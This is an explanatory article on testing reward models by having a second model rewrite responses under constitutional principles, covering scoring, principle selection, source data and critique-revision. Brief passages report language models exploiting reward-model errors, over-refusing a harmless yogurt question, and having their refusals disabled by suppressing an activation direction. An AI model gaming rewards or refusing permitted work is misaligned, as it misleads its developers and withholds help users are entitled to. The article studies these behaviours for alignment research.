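# Testing reward models by rewriting text under constitutional principles

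## Reward models and the question the test asks

A reward model is a neural network that takes a user's query and a response and returns one number, which is higher for responses it has learned people prefer. AI developers use these numbers to train language models, the systems behind chatbots, so traits the reward model scores highly tend to show up in the finished chatbot. The values behind the scores are encoded only in the network's learned weights, so a developer who downloads a reward model cannot look up whether it rewards honesty more than politeness.

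One way to test a reward model is to have a second language model rewrite a response so that it follows a stated principle, such as "The AI should tell the truth", and then measure how much the reward model's score changes. Douw Marx described this procedure in early 2025 in *Constitutional sensitivities of LLM reward models*, borrowing the rewriting step from Constitutional AI, a training method developed at the AI company Anthropic.

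Reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2026) divides into three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences, typically by asking people which of two responses to the same query is better, and train a reward model on the answers. Finally, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The reward model replaces human judges in this step because training produces far more text than people could read. RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows a language model's initial training on large amounts of text, but it is the part that deals with style and with preferences that are hard to spell out.

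A reward model's score is a proxy for human judgement, and a language model trained to maximise the score is also rewarded for exploiting its errors. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes language models that were trained with a heavy weight on harmlessness and refused to answer "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The reward model used to train them scored such refusals highly, while a different harmlessness reward model, held out for evaluation, penalised them. Anyone choosing between the two reward models would want to know about this difference before training.

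### The Bradley-Terry formula

Developers usually build a reward model out of an existing language model. They attach a small extra layer that reads the network's final internal state and turns it into a single number. Human judges supply comparisons, however, and a comparison has no number in it. The Bradley-Terry formula, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, bridges the gap. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same query, then

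P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A gap of one point gives about 73%, two points about 88%, and three points about 95%. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where "chosen" is the response the judge picked and "rejected" is the other.

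The scores enter this formula only through their difference. Adding 100 to both leaves the probability unchanged, so a score of 3 has no meaning by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the added constant can even vary from query to query without changing how well the scores fit the training data. Scores can therefore be safely compared only between responses to the same query. If a reward model gives 3 to an answer about cooking and 1 to an answer about taxes, the cooking answer is not necessarily better.

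Reward models also score on different scales. In theory, a one-point gap means the same odds in every Bradley-Terry model, but developers can train reward models in other ways. For example, they can fit the network to existing numerical ratings, as Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) describe in *reWordBench*. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models from RewardBench, a public benchmark and leaderboard, score every token in their vocabularies (a token is a word or a piece of one) as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The average score was −30.4 in one model and 16.6 in another, and the variance ranged from below 0.001 to about 12. A one-point change would be less than a third of a standard deviation in the model with the widest spread and more than thirty standard deviations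 in the model with the narrowest. Raw score changes from different reward models therefore need rescaling before they can be compared.

### What accuracy leaves out

Developers normally judge a reward model by its accuracy, which is how often it gives the chosen response the higher score in comparisons it has not seen in training. The formal definition in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) counts a tie as half. RewardBench reports accuracy, and its successor, *RewardBench 2* (2025), also uses accuracy-based tests.

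A comparison records which response won but not which of its features made it win. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) makes this point about Bradley-Terry training, and it applies to testing too. If the chosen response is both more honest and longer than the rejected one, a reward model can get the pair right by responding to either honesty or length.

RewardBench's mathematics pairs had this kind of flaw. The chosen solution always put the final answer in a typeset box, while the rejected solution always put it under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats and left the mathematics unchanged, accuracy fell, in one case from above 95% to 73%, because the reward models had been relying partly on the formatting.

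Reward models with similar accuracy can also differ in their values. Two of the ten reward models in the 2025 vocabulary experiment came from a single developer, who trained them on the same preference data but built one on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. They are the two models that Marx tested. As of 31 January 2025, their overall RewardBench scores were 88.4 and 90.9, and their scores on its safety section were half a point apart. Yet the top-scoring word was "love" for the Gemma-based model and "freedom" for the Llama-based model.

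Because one question is weak evidence, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, repeated the exercise with 54 variants of the question and with word lists compiled by psychologists. Across ten reward models, those built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement ("success", "capability") higher, while those built on Gemma ranked words about relationships ("friends", "family") higher. The difference was medium-sized by the usual statistical standard. The researchers then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training, then levelled off before closing. Bringing the two close together took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and even then models built on a third base model, Qwen, still differed from those built on Llama.

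These experiments used one-word answers, so they do not establish how the same reward models treat a full chatbot response. Accuracy does give some clue to how a model scores words. In the 2025 experiment, models with similar RewardBench ranks tended to order the vocabulary similarly, and similar rank mattered much more than a shared base model. But a developer with two well-ranked candidates cannot tell from the leaderboard which one leans towards "love".

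Accuracy also doesn't reliably predict how well a reward model will work in training. *R-Align* (2026) compared two generative reward models, which write out a verdict instead of returning only a score, that did about equally well on standard benchmarks. When each was used to train the same language model, reward rose steadily in both runs, but the trained model's quality kept improving in one and collapsed in the other. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training is slow when a reward model gives nearly the same score to all of the language model's outputs, no matter how accurately it ranks them. Accuracy also counts all wrong rankings equally, but *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that some are harmless or even helpful. The paper's proposed measure, which weights errors by their harm, usually tracked the trained model's performance better than accuracy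 did, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

### Sensitivity and invariance

A more direct approach is to change a text and see whether the score changes. A reward model is sensitive to a property if its score changes when that property does, for instance when a false claim in the response is replaced with a true one. It is invariant to a change if the score stays the same, as it should when a rewording preserves the meaning. Wu and colleagues write invariance as RM(x, y) ≈ RM(x̃, ỹ), where x is the query, y is the response, and the tilde marks a version with the same meaning. They treat sensitivity to edits that alter meaning as the complementary property to measure.

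A good reward model needs both invariance and sensitivity, and either is easy to get alone. A function that returns 5 for every text is invariant but useless. A function that counts letters reacts to almost any edit, but letter count doesn't measure quality.

Real reward models are far from invariant to small changes in text. Wu and colleagues applied 28 kinds of small change to RewardBench, including paraphrases, typing errors and extra spaces around punctuation. On the benchmark's ordinary chat questions, the accuracy of a reward model trained in the standard way fell from 93.6% to 78.3%. Some changes can justify a slightly lower score. Wrapping a response in quotation marks, for example, preserves its meaning but makes it uglier. Wu and colleagues therefore mostly altered both responses in a pair and checked whether the better one still scored higher.

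Training can target both properties at once. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) separates the causal attributes of a response, such as factual accuracy, from spurious ones that correlate with quality in the training data, such as length and formatting. A language model improves or degrades one causal attribute of an answer, and the reward model learns to score the better version higher. For invariance, the researchers pair two answers with an unrelated question that neither helps answer, and label them as a tie. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose by up to 5.4%.

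Which attributes count as spurious depends partly on what the tester cares about. Formatting, for example, is spurious in a test for honesty but not in one for readability. A test of values therefore has to specify first which property it measures, and Marx's test does this with a written principle.

### The test

The procedure has five steps.

1. Choose a set of principles, each a single sentence stating how an AI should behave.
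2. Take a collection of source texts, meaning queries with responses. Have a language model, the rewriter, critique and revise each response under one principle at a time. Each revision, together with its unchanged query, is a perturbed text.
3. Score both versions with the reward model and subtract. The effect is r(query, revised response) − r(query, original response).
4. Summarise the effects for each principle over all the texts, for example by their mean. This summary is the reward model's sensitivity to the principle.
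5. Compare the sensitivities between principles and, once they are on a common scale, between reward models.

If a reward model scores a response −4.0 and a more truthful revision −2.5, the effect of the revision is 1.5. One such effect is weak evidence that the model rewards truthfulness, since the revision may have improved the response in some other way, but a few hundred of them show whether edits under "tell the truth" move the score more than edits under another principle.

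Comparing honest and dishonest responses from an existing collection takes less work than rewriting, but texts that differ in one respect tend to differ in others. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) points out that such a comparison mixes the effects of all these differences. Rewriting at least holds the query fixed and starts from the same response. Most of the method's difficulty arises because the rewriter may also correct the spelling or add length, and a reward model that lacks invariance will react to those changes too.

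Marx did the test as an individual project for a technical AI alignment course run by BlueDot, an organisation that teaches AI safety, and published it as a web post with code and data. The post covers two small reward models, of about two and three billion parameters, and gives their RewardBench figures as of 31 January 2025. Marx describes the results as preliminary. The aim was practical, and Marx compares picking a reward model to hiring a dog trainer. Some owners allow dogs on the couch and some do not, so they would like to know the trainer's policy before the training starts.

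*Constitutional sensitivities of LLM reward models* describes its method as perturbing prompts, but only the response changes. The post uses "prompt" for the reward model's whole input, including both query and response. The word usually means only what the user types, and Lambert follows that usage in separating the prompt x from the completion y. Marx's templates contain both parts, with instructions to revise only the response. In the post's worked example, a user asks how to drown a fish. The rewrite keeps the question and replaces a flippant answer with one about treating fish with care.

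Bradley-Terry training leaves an arbitrary constant in the scores for each query. Subtracting one score from another removes that constant only when both scores are for the same query. If the rewriter changed the query as well as the response, part of the measured effect could be the difference between two arbitrary constants.

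## Choosing the principles and the texts to rewrite

The result of a rewriting test depends on the principles the tester picks and the texts the rewriter starts from. Marx took both from public Anthropic datasets. The principles come from a 2023 exercise in which about 1,000 Americans voted on rules for a chatbot, and the texts are 200 responses that crowdworkers had judged the worse of two.

### A public vote on AI behaviour

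Anthropic ran the vote with the Collective Intelligence Project so that people other than AI developers could write a chatbot's constitution. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe the process in *Collective Constitutional AI*. They recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and geography, but admitted only people who had already read about and discussed generative AI. Participants used Polis, an online platform for collecting opinions from large groups, to mark short statements such as "The AI should tell the truth" with "agree", "disagree" or "pass". After 30 votes, they could add their own statements. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements, which moderators cut to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant or offensive entries.

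To find groups of like-minded voters, the researchers treated each participant's votes as a row of numbers. They used principal component analysis to find the two directions along which the rows differed most, which gave each participant a position on a two-dimensional map. The k-means algorithm then divided the map into clusters, assigning each person to the cluster with the nearest centre. The result was two groups, one nearly twice as large as the other.

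The groups agreed on most statements. To choose the final principles, Huang and colleagues multiplied the two groups' rates of agreement with each statement. A statement that 95% of each group supports gets 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. A statement with 99% support in one group and 60% in the other gets about 0.59, which is below the cutoff of 0.723. Multiplying makes it harder for the larger group to outvote the smaller one, though *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the process still involves a kind of majority rule. Anthropic (2023) published the resulting constitution of 75 principles.

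In *Constitutional sensitivities of LLM reward models*, Marx instead defines consensus as the share of a single group that agrees with a statement, and takes the ten highest-scoring statements from each group. A statement with 99% support in one group therefore qualifies even if the other group rejects it, and the smaller group contributes as many principles as the larger. Rewriting 200 source texts under each of the twenty principles produces 4,000 rewrites, or fewer if the two groups' lists overlap.

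Marx's ranking favours uncontroversial principles. According to Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), the groups disagreed over whether an AI should put the common good above individual rights, or individual liberty above collective welfare. Testing with statements like these would show more clearly which side a reward model scores higher. The ranking includes them only if one group supports them about as strongly as it supports honesty, which limits how much we can learn from comparing the two groups.

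### What makes a principle testable

Principles for a rewriting test must concern something visible in a single response, because the rewriter can only change words. A popular principle may not meet this requirement. The moderators of the public vote removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the chatbot had no means of reporting anything. A rewriter can't report anything either, and could at most add a false claim to have done so.

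The source texts also have to be relevant to the principle. Anthropic trained one model on the public constitution and another on its own, using the same prompts for both. It later called this "likely a mistake", because some of the public principles may have been irrelevant to those prompts. A rewriting test can have the same problem. A rewriter asked to make a reply about shoplifting more accessible to people with disabilities will probably change nothing, or change something unrelated. If the average effect is close to zero, the tester can't tell whether the reward model is insensitive to accessibility or the rewrites didn't change it. The same problem arises when nearly every source text already follows the principle.

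Principles also need to differ from one another in practice. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) wrote 50 test questions for ten principles, each question with one response that followed the principle and one that did not. Llama-3-8B, a small language model from Meta, picked the intended response 90.0% of the time when given the matching principle. Given a principle meant for a different question, it still picked that response 77.1% of the time, mostly because the other principle also applied. Good responses tend to satisfy many principles at once, so rewrites under two principles are likely to overlap. Marx acknowledges that closely related principles are unlikely to be independent.

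*C3AI* includes a method for reducing such overlap. The researchers had Llama-3-8B apply 185 principles to 1,800 conversations and linked the principles whose choices were correlated. The principles fell into six clusters, and dropping redundant and unstable principles left 14. The twenty most popular statements from the public vote were all in one cluster, including the ones about good qualities and telling the truth. Some of the least popular statements were there too, and the clusters mostly follow the lists the principles came from, so similar wording may explain part of the pattern. Even so, a tester who takes only the most popular statements may end up with only a few distinct ideas.

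### Broad and narrow principles

Two of those twenty popular statements show the trade-off between scope and clarity. One is that the AI should have good qualities. The other is that it should ask for clarification when it is unsure what the user is asking.

Under the broad principle, a rewriter could correct a fact, remove an insult, add a heading or finish a broken sentence. The score will probably rise, but this shows little more than that the reward model prefers better responses. Under the narrow principle, the main edit is to add a question to the user, so a score change is much easier to interpret. However, only ambiguous queries call for that edit. "The AI should tell the truth" falls between the two. A tester can check whether a rewrite is more accurate than the original, but only if the original made a factual claim.

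In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) studied the same trade-off in training. They had a language model choose the better of two responses under a written principle, then trained reward models on its choices. One reward model was trained on choices made under specific principles against five traits, such as a stated desire for power or self-preservation. Another used the same questions and responses, but the language model chose under nine general principles about what is good for humanity.

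The researchers then tested both reward models on questions that each had a harmless and a risky answer. On some traits, the model trained on general principles did nearly as well as the one trained on specific principles. It did worst on statements in which an AI insists on having its own identity, scoring the harmless answer higher nearly 60% of the time. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait has a weaker connection to the good of humanity. However, the general principles worked better than the specific ones for recognising ordinary harmful content.

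The general principles worked against the five traits only in the largest reward model, which had 175 billion parameters. That result comes from 2023 models choosing between responses, so it is weak evidence of how large a rewriter has to be today. A more lasting concern, which Kundu and colleagues acknowledge, is that a short, general constitution leaves important ethical questions to an opaque model. In a rewriting test, the rewriter would decide what "good qualities" means, so two rewriters could interpret the phrase differently and produce different sensitivities for the same reward model.

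A tester can reduce this dependence by breaking a broad principle into concrete rules. *Chain of Alignment* (Konya, 2024) describes a process in which the public sets the objectives and experts write the rules. In a trial on mental health, at least 96% of the US public, give or take two points, supported the objectives. Ratings from an automated evaluator applying the experts' rules correlated at 0.84 with those of human experts. A tester could use each such rule as a separate principle in a rewriting test.

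### How to word a principle

A tester can also state the same idea in different ways. "The AI should be honest" is positive and describes a trait, while "The AI should not lie" is negative and describes a behaviour. Kyrychenko and colleagues examined whether such differences matter. They had Llama-3-8B use each of 185 principles to choose between two responses from datasets in which people had already picked a favourite. Its choices matched the human ones 57.8% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

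Positively worded principles had 1.27 times the odds of matching the human choice. Odds are the chance of a match divided by the chance of a mismatch, so this would raise a 55% match rate to about 61%. Principles about traits had 0.95 times the odds of principles about behaviour, a difference of little more than one percentage point. The advantage of positive, behaviour-based wording was therefore modest, and most of it came from the positive wording.

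The pattern was different when the researchers fine-tuned two models on principles from Anthropic's constitution. Llama-3-8B then compared their responses with the original model's, one principle at a time. The fine-tuned models did best on negatively worded safety rules, such as choosing the least threatening or aggressive response, where they won about 63% of comparisons. They won only about 25% on the principle of putting humanity's good before the AI's own interests. Kyrychenko and colleagues suggest that models follow clear rules about what to avoid more easily than abstract ideals.

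The two experiments give a reason to keep the wording of principles consistent, but neither involved rewriting, so they don't show which wording produces the best rewrites. Reward models learn from human preferences, so if positive wording leads to edits that people like more, it could raise the measured sensitivity even when the underlying value is the same. A tester comparing honesty with harmlessness should therefore phrase both positively or both negatively. Testing each principle in both forms would show how much the wording matters.

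### Whether the votes reflect considered values

Someone who clicks "agree" next to "The AI should have good qualities" may never have thought about it. Survey researchers use the term "non-attitudes" for answers from people with no real opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many of the human judgements behind RLHF are non-attitudes, and they extend the argument to the principles behind Constitutional AI.

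The evidence comes from people rating chatbot exchanges and prompts. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another read the same request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor in two different wordings, and rated one 100 for harmfulness and the other 0. Across pairs of prompts with equivalent meaning, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points on a 100-point scale.

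Such errors average out across many people only if they are random. Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent raters judged content to be less harmful, by about 13 points on average, so adding more raters of the same kind would not remove the bias. Votes on principles could have a similar problem if people with no view tend to agree with whatever sounds good.

A stronger reply is that some preferences are real and researchers can check for them. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many judgements reflect stable views, especially when one response is clearly better than another. They suggest testing whether people give the same answer at different times and under different wordings. They present no such test of votes on constitutional principles, so we don't know how far their objection applies to those votes. In the public vote, people without an opinion on a statement could pass.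 The votes are publicly available, and the pool contained near-duplicates such as "The AI should tell the truth" and "AI should not lie", so a researcher could check whether people who saw both gave consistent answers.

Huang and colleagues note that they showed participants no examples of chatbot behaviour and gave them little chance to deliberate, and that people who agree on a principle may disagree about how to apply it. For example, two people could both vote for honesty but disagree about whether a chatbot should volunteer a grim medical prognosis.

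The objection matters most when the tester is judging whose values a reward model reflects. A reward model can be sensitive to honesty whether or not anyone voted for honesty, but the claim that it suits one group of Americans better than another depends on whether the votes show what those people want.

### The source texts

Marx's 200 source texts come from the "harmless-base" portion of the test set of hh-rlhf, a collection of human preferences that Anthropic released in 2022. For this portion, crowdworkers tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something harmful, then marked the more harmful of two responses, which became the "rejected" response. Marx used only rejected responses.

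The source texts are rejected responses because these leave the rewriter room to make changes. An aligned model can improve a bad response, but Marx expects that it will not make a good one worse. If the source texts were already polite, truthful and harmless, many rewrites would barely differ from the originals, and the effects would be small for every principle. But choosing rejected texts does not remove the rewriter's bias, since almost any rewrite of a bad response is likely to raise its score.

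An independent audit found serious problems with this data. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read about 4,200 of the responses that crowdworkers had chosen as the less harmful of two. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the chatbot declined for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the chatbot failed to answer properly, for example by repeating the question or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and crowdworkers had chosen them only because the alternative was worse.

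The audit did not label the rejected responses that Marx used. But if the better response in a pair was harmful, the rejected one probably was too, so a large share of Marx's source texts are likely harmful. Others may be broken or evasive. If the source text is nonsense, a rewriter told to make it truthful has to turn it into a proper answer first, and the reward model may respond to that repair more than to the truthfulness.

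The queries are uneven as well. Anthropic deliberately gave the crowdworkers no definition of harm, and their queries ranged from violent crime to "If you were eating alphabet soup, what would you write?" Chehbouni and colleagues found that the harmlessness data leans towards slurs and crime, while the helpfulness data from the same collection covers subjects such as cooking and history. Sensitivities measured on Marx's sample therefore describe how a reward model scores replies to provocative queries, and may not carry over to ordinary requests, such as asking for a recipe.

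A broader test could add ordinary requests, as Kyrychenko and colleagues did with five datasets of harmful, helpful and general conversations. It could also drop queries to which a principle doesn't apply and report results separately for harmful and merely broken source texts. More than 200 models have been trained on hh-rlhf, so a tester should check whether the reward model under test is one of them. Marx used the test set, which avoids overlap with the training data only if the model's developers didn't train on it.

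### Changing the query instead

Changing the query while keeping the response the same makes little sense for most constitutional principles, because they describe how the AI should behave and the query contains the user's words. It is more useful for testing whether a reward model's score depends on what the user asked.

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, tested this with pairs of similar instructions that need different answers. For example, one question asks what RAM stands for in computing, and the other asks what ROM stands for. The researchers did not have a model rewrite anything. They searched existing datasets for instructions that were similar but not equivalent, then swapped the instructions or the responses within each pair. If q₁ and q₂ are the two instructions and y₁ and y₂ are their correct responses, a consistent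 reward model should pass two checks:

- Response consistency: r(q₁, y₁) > r(q₁, y₂). For the RAM question, the RAM answer scores higher than the ROM answer.
- Instruction consistency: r(q₁, y₁) > r(q₂, y₁). The RAM answer scores higher with the RAM question than with the ROM question.

Reward models built on LLaMA-7B, an early Meta model, passed the response check 53.6% of the time and the instruction check 49.4%, when guessing would give 50%. Human judges scored about 82% on both checks, but the judges were three of the researchers and rated only 100 examples.

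The low score on instruction consistency is partly due to Bradley-Terry training, which leaves an arbitrary constant in the scores for each query. The check compares scores for different queries, so these constants affect the result. The low score on response consistency is harder to explain this way, because both responses answer the same query.

A tester can change the query and still avoid the constant by scoring both responses under both queries and comparing the gaps:

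[r(q₁, y₁) − r(q₁, y₂)] − [r(q₂, y₁) − r(q₂, y₂)].

Each bracket contains scores for only one query, so that query's constant cancels. If the RAM answer leads by two points under the RAM question and trails by one under the ROM question, the result is 2 − (−1) = 3. A result near zero would mean that the reward model's preference between the two answers hardly depends on the question.

Shen and colleagues raised response consistency to 57.3% and instruction consistency to 54.1% with two techniques, one that varied the training data and one that averaged scores over similar training examples. They also found that a chatbot trained with a more consistent reward model gave more useful responses. These results come from small, early reward models. Later research, including the 2025 work on invariance and causal rubrics, still varies both the query and the response.

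## How critique and revision change a text

Constitutional AI used critique and revision to produce training data. Revisions good enough for training can still be unsuitable for a test, because they often change much more than the principle requires.

### The original procedure

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wanted to train a harmless chatbot without asking people to label harmful responses. They began with a language model that they had trained only to be helpful, so it often went along with harmful requests. The model then worked through a loop:

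1. It answers a hostile query. In the paper's example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends a (made-up) hacking app.
2. It receives a critique request, such as to identify ways in which its answer is harmful, unethical or illegal. It replies that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be against the law.
3. It receives a matching revision request, to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. The new answer advises against hacking and warns of legal trouble.
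4. The new answer replaces the old one, and the model critiques and revises it again.

Each pair of requests counted as one principle. The researchers wrote 16, many of them similar, and drew one at random for every round. People had written about 42,000 of the 182,831 queries, and a language model had written the rest. Four revisions per query produced more than 730,000 revised answers. The researchers then trained a new model on the revisions from all four rounds, mixed with ordinary helpful answers. This model was less harmful than the helpful-only model. Marx's test doesn't use the second stage of Constitutional AI, in which a model compares pairs of answers under the principles.

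The first revision usually removed most of the harm, and later ones made smaller changes. In one example, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store and the model gives tips. The first revision advises against stealing and suggests food banks. The second critique describes this answer as perfect, but the model rewords it anyway. The third critique recommends stating that theft is illegal, which the answer already does. The fourth, apparently written under a principle about children, criticizes the talk of illegality, and the final revision leaves it out.

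Bai and colleagues also scored the revisions with three of their own reward models, each trained on human preferences. Scores from the harmlessness model rose with every revision, while scores from the helpfulness model fell. Scores also rose on a third model, trained on both kinds of preference. The experiment resembles Marx's test in that the same rewrites raised one reward model's scores and lowered another's. However, the researchers drew the principles at random and reported scores by revision round, so the results don't show which principles affected the scores.

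### From training to testing

Marx kept the critique and the revision but changed most of the setting.

| | Constitutional AI | Marx's test |
|---|---|---|
| Original response | Written by the model that revises it | Taken from an existing dataset |
| Rewriter | A model trained only to be helpful | GPT-4o-mini, an aligned model from OpenAI |
| Principle | Drawn at random for each round | The same for all 200 source texts, then the next one |
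| Rounds | Four | One |
| Use of the revision | Training data | Input to the reward model under test |

Drawing principles at random gave Bai and colleagues more varied training data, but a tester needs to know which principle caused a score change. Stopping after one round makes the cause easier to identify, because by the fourth round of the grocery example, the text reflects several principles and rewordings that none of them required.

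The standard for a good revision also differs between training and testing. A developer who wants training data needs answers better than the originals, and it does little harm if a more honest answer is also longer and friendlier. In a test, the extra length and friendliness are off-target changes, meaning changes to anything other than what the principle covers.

Off-target changes can cause problems even in training. *Constitution or Collapse?* (Zhang, 2025) repeated the Constitutional AI procedure with Llama 3-8B. Many of the revisions contained repeated emojis, though none of the principles called for them. The model trained on these revisions learned to repeat itself and sometimes ended its answers with the same polite goodbye over and over. If a rewriter adds emojis to its revisions, every measured sensitivity will partly reflect how the reward model scores emojis.

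### "Fish are friends, not food"

*Constitutional sensitivities of LLM reward models* includes the two prompt templates Marx used. The first gives GPT-4o-mini the query, the response and a critique request, and tells it to critique the response briefly. The second gives it the same three items plus the critique and a revision request, and tells it to reply with only the revised response.

Marx inserts each principle into two stock sentences, a request to identify specific ways the response fails to conform to the desired behaviour and a request to make it conform more closely. Bai and colleagues wrote each pair of requests by hand. In one critique request, they ask the model to discuss whether the response is insensitive, and in another they ask for the strongest argument that it is harmful. Marx's stock sentences suit a test better because differences in results between principles can't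 come from how the requests are phrased.

Neither template tells the model to leave the rest of the response unchanged. Marx's worked example shows what can happen as a result. Its principle, "Fish are friends, not food," comes from Bruce, the shark in the film *Finding Nemo* who has sworn off eating fish. Marx made up the query, "How can I drown a fish?", and the response, "Lots and and lots of water my friend!"

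The critique lists four faults:

- The response promotes harm to a living creature.
- It lacks empathy for the fish.
- Its humour is inappropriate.
- It misses a chance to educate the user about fish and their place in ecosystems.

Only the first two follow from Bruce's principle, because a friend of fish can make jokes and has no duty to teach ecology. The revision still addresses all four. It begins by saying that fish deserve care and respect, then steers the user away from harming them and towards appreciating their beauty and their role in ecosystems. It ends with an offer to help the user learn about fish or look after them.

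Besides following the principle, the revised response differs from the original in at least six ways:

- It has 51 words instead of 8.
- The doubled "and" is gone.
- The joke is gone, and so is "my friend".
- It contains a mild reproach to the user.
- It mentions ecosystems.
- It offers further help.

A reward model that favors long, polite answers that end with an offer of help would probably score this revision higher even if it gave no weight to fish welfare. A much smaller edit would be "Lots and and lots of water my friend, but fish are friends, so please don't!" This keeps the joke and the typing error, so a change in score would more likely reflect the principle. It is also a worse answer, and an aligned model is unlikely to write it unless the tester asks for the smallest possible change.

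The example also shows how the critique can widen the edit. The mention of ecosystems comes from the fourth fault, which GPT-4o-mini introduced in its critique. That raises the question of whether a tester should ask for a critique at all.

### Whether the critique helps

Bai and colleagues compared revisions written after a critique with revisions written directly. The critique led to higher harmlessness scores for small models but made no noticeable difference for large ones. The researchers found that some critiques from their largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, were reasonable, but many were inaccurate or overstated. The revisions were still generally less harmful than the originals. The researchers kept the critique step mainly because it might make the model's reasoning more visible.

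Visible reasoning also helps testers. Marx published the critiques along with the rewrites, so anyone can check whether an odd revision began with an odd critique. The harmlessness scores are a poor guide to whether a test needs critiques, because they came from a reward model. A critique that leads to a longer, more polite revision might raise those scores without making the edit more precise.

More recently, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of a critique's content from the effect of simply trying again. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, they had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, revise its own answers to writing tasks. The original answers had an average quality score of 72.33. The researchers kept the original answers and the reviser the same and varied only the feedback.

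| Feedback given to the reviser | Average gain |
|---|---|
| None | 0.97 |
| The same general advice for every answer | 1.01 |
| A critique of a different answer | 0.55 |
| A critique from a much larger model with no special training | 1.49 |
| A critique from a small model trained to help this reviser | 2.78 |

Good critiques clearly helped, provided they were about the answer being revised. But critiques from a general-purpose model with no special training, the kind most like Marx's, gained only about half a point more than no critique. Answers also improved when the model received no feedback or feedback on a different text, so part of the improvement comes from rewriting itself. In a test of principles, that part would appear as a rewrite effect shared across principles.

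Kim and colleagues also replaced either the critic or the reviser with a larger model. An AI judge rated the larger critics' critiques more highly, but the revisions gained at most 0.15 points more on a ten-point scale. Larger revisers, working from the same critiques, gained between 0.31 and 0.56 points more. One reason is that a better critique may demand more than the reviser can do. For a martial-arts story, the smaller critic suggested adding a rival and strengthening the mentor, and the reviser largely did so. The larger critic's feedback called for the symbolism, motives, climax, ending and dialogue to work together, which the reviser achieved only in parts. A tester with a limited budget would therefore do better to spend it on the reviser and ask for critiques that point to specific, local changes.

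Small models can also fail at critique. Chacón Menke and Tan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tested four models with seven to nine billion parameters. They first disabled the models' refusals by suppressing a single direction in their internal activity. Each model then answered 90 harmful requests, critiqued its answers and revised them. Revision made the two Llama-based models' answers much less harmful. It helped less with Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5, mostly because their critiques missed the harm, and some critiques suggested ways to improve the harmful answer.

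All four models could still recognise harm fairly well in multiple-choice questions, so the weaker ones had this ability but didn't use it when writing critiques. Disabling refusals also damaged Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 more than the Llama models, which may explain part of the difference. The study had no condition without a critique, so it can't show how much the critiques contributed.

Another option is to have a stronger model write the critique. *Self-Directed Synthetic Dialogues and Revisions* (2024) used GPT-4 for the critiques and open models for the revisions, because the open models it used could not produce stable critiques of their own conversations. Open models have improved a great deal since then.

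A capable rewriter, then, probably doesn't need a critique to produce a better text. But a tester wants to change how well the text follows the principle and as little else as possible. None of these experiments measured whether critiques make edits narrower or wider, though the critique in the fish example made the edit wider. A tester could find out by rewriting a sample of texts with and without critiques and comparing the off-target changes.

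### Requests that assume a fault

For the critique, Marx asks GPT-4o-mini for specific ways in which the response fails to follow the principle, which presupposes that it does fail. If the source text is already truthful, GPT-4o-mini has to invent a fault or ignore the instruction.

Hints that an answer is wrong can make a model abandon a correct one. In *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), researchers gave language models feedback on their answers to problems about cause and effect. When the feedback included a cue that the answer was incorrect, GPT-5.2 abandoned 35 of 147 correct answers. Without the cue, it abandoned none of 146. GPT-4 Turbo abandoned 23 of 147 with the cue and 3 of 147 without it. The effect on rewrites could be smaller, because these were reasoning problems with right answers and "incorrect" is a more direct hint than Marx's wording.

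The simplest remedy is to let the model say that no critique is needed. Marx based the code on *Migrating from ConstitutionalChain*, a guide from LangChain, which is a software library for building applications with language models. The critique prompt in LangChain's documentation tells the model to specify if no critique is needed, but Marx's template lacks this instruction. Chacón Menke and Tan found a similar fix by trial and error. Their critique prompt asks the model to recommend refusing "if necessary", and they report that this wording, together with an explicit list of types of harm, stopped the model from flagging harmless responses.

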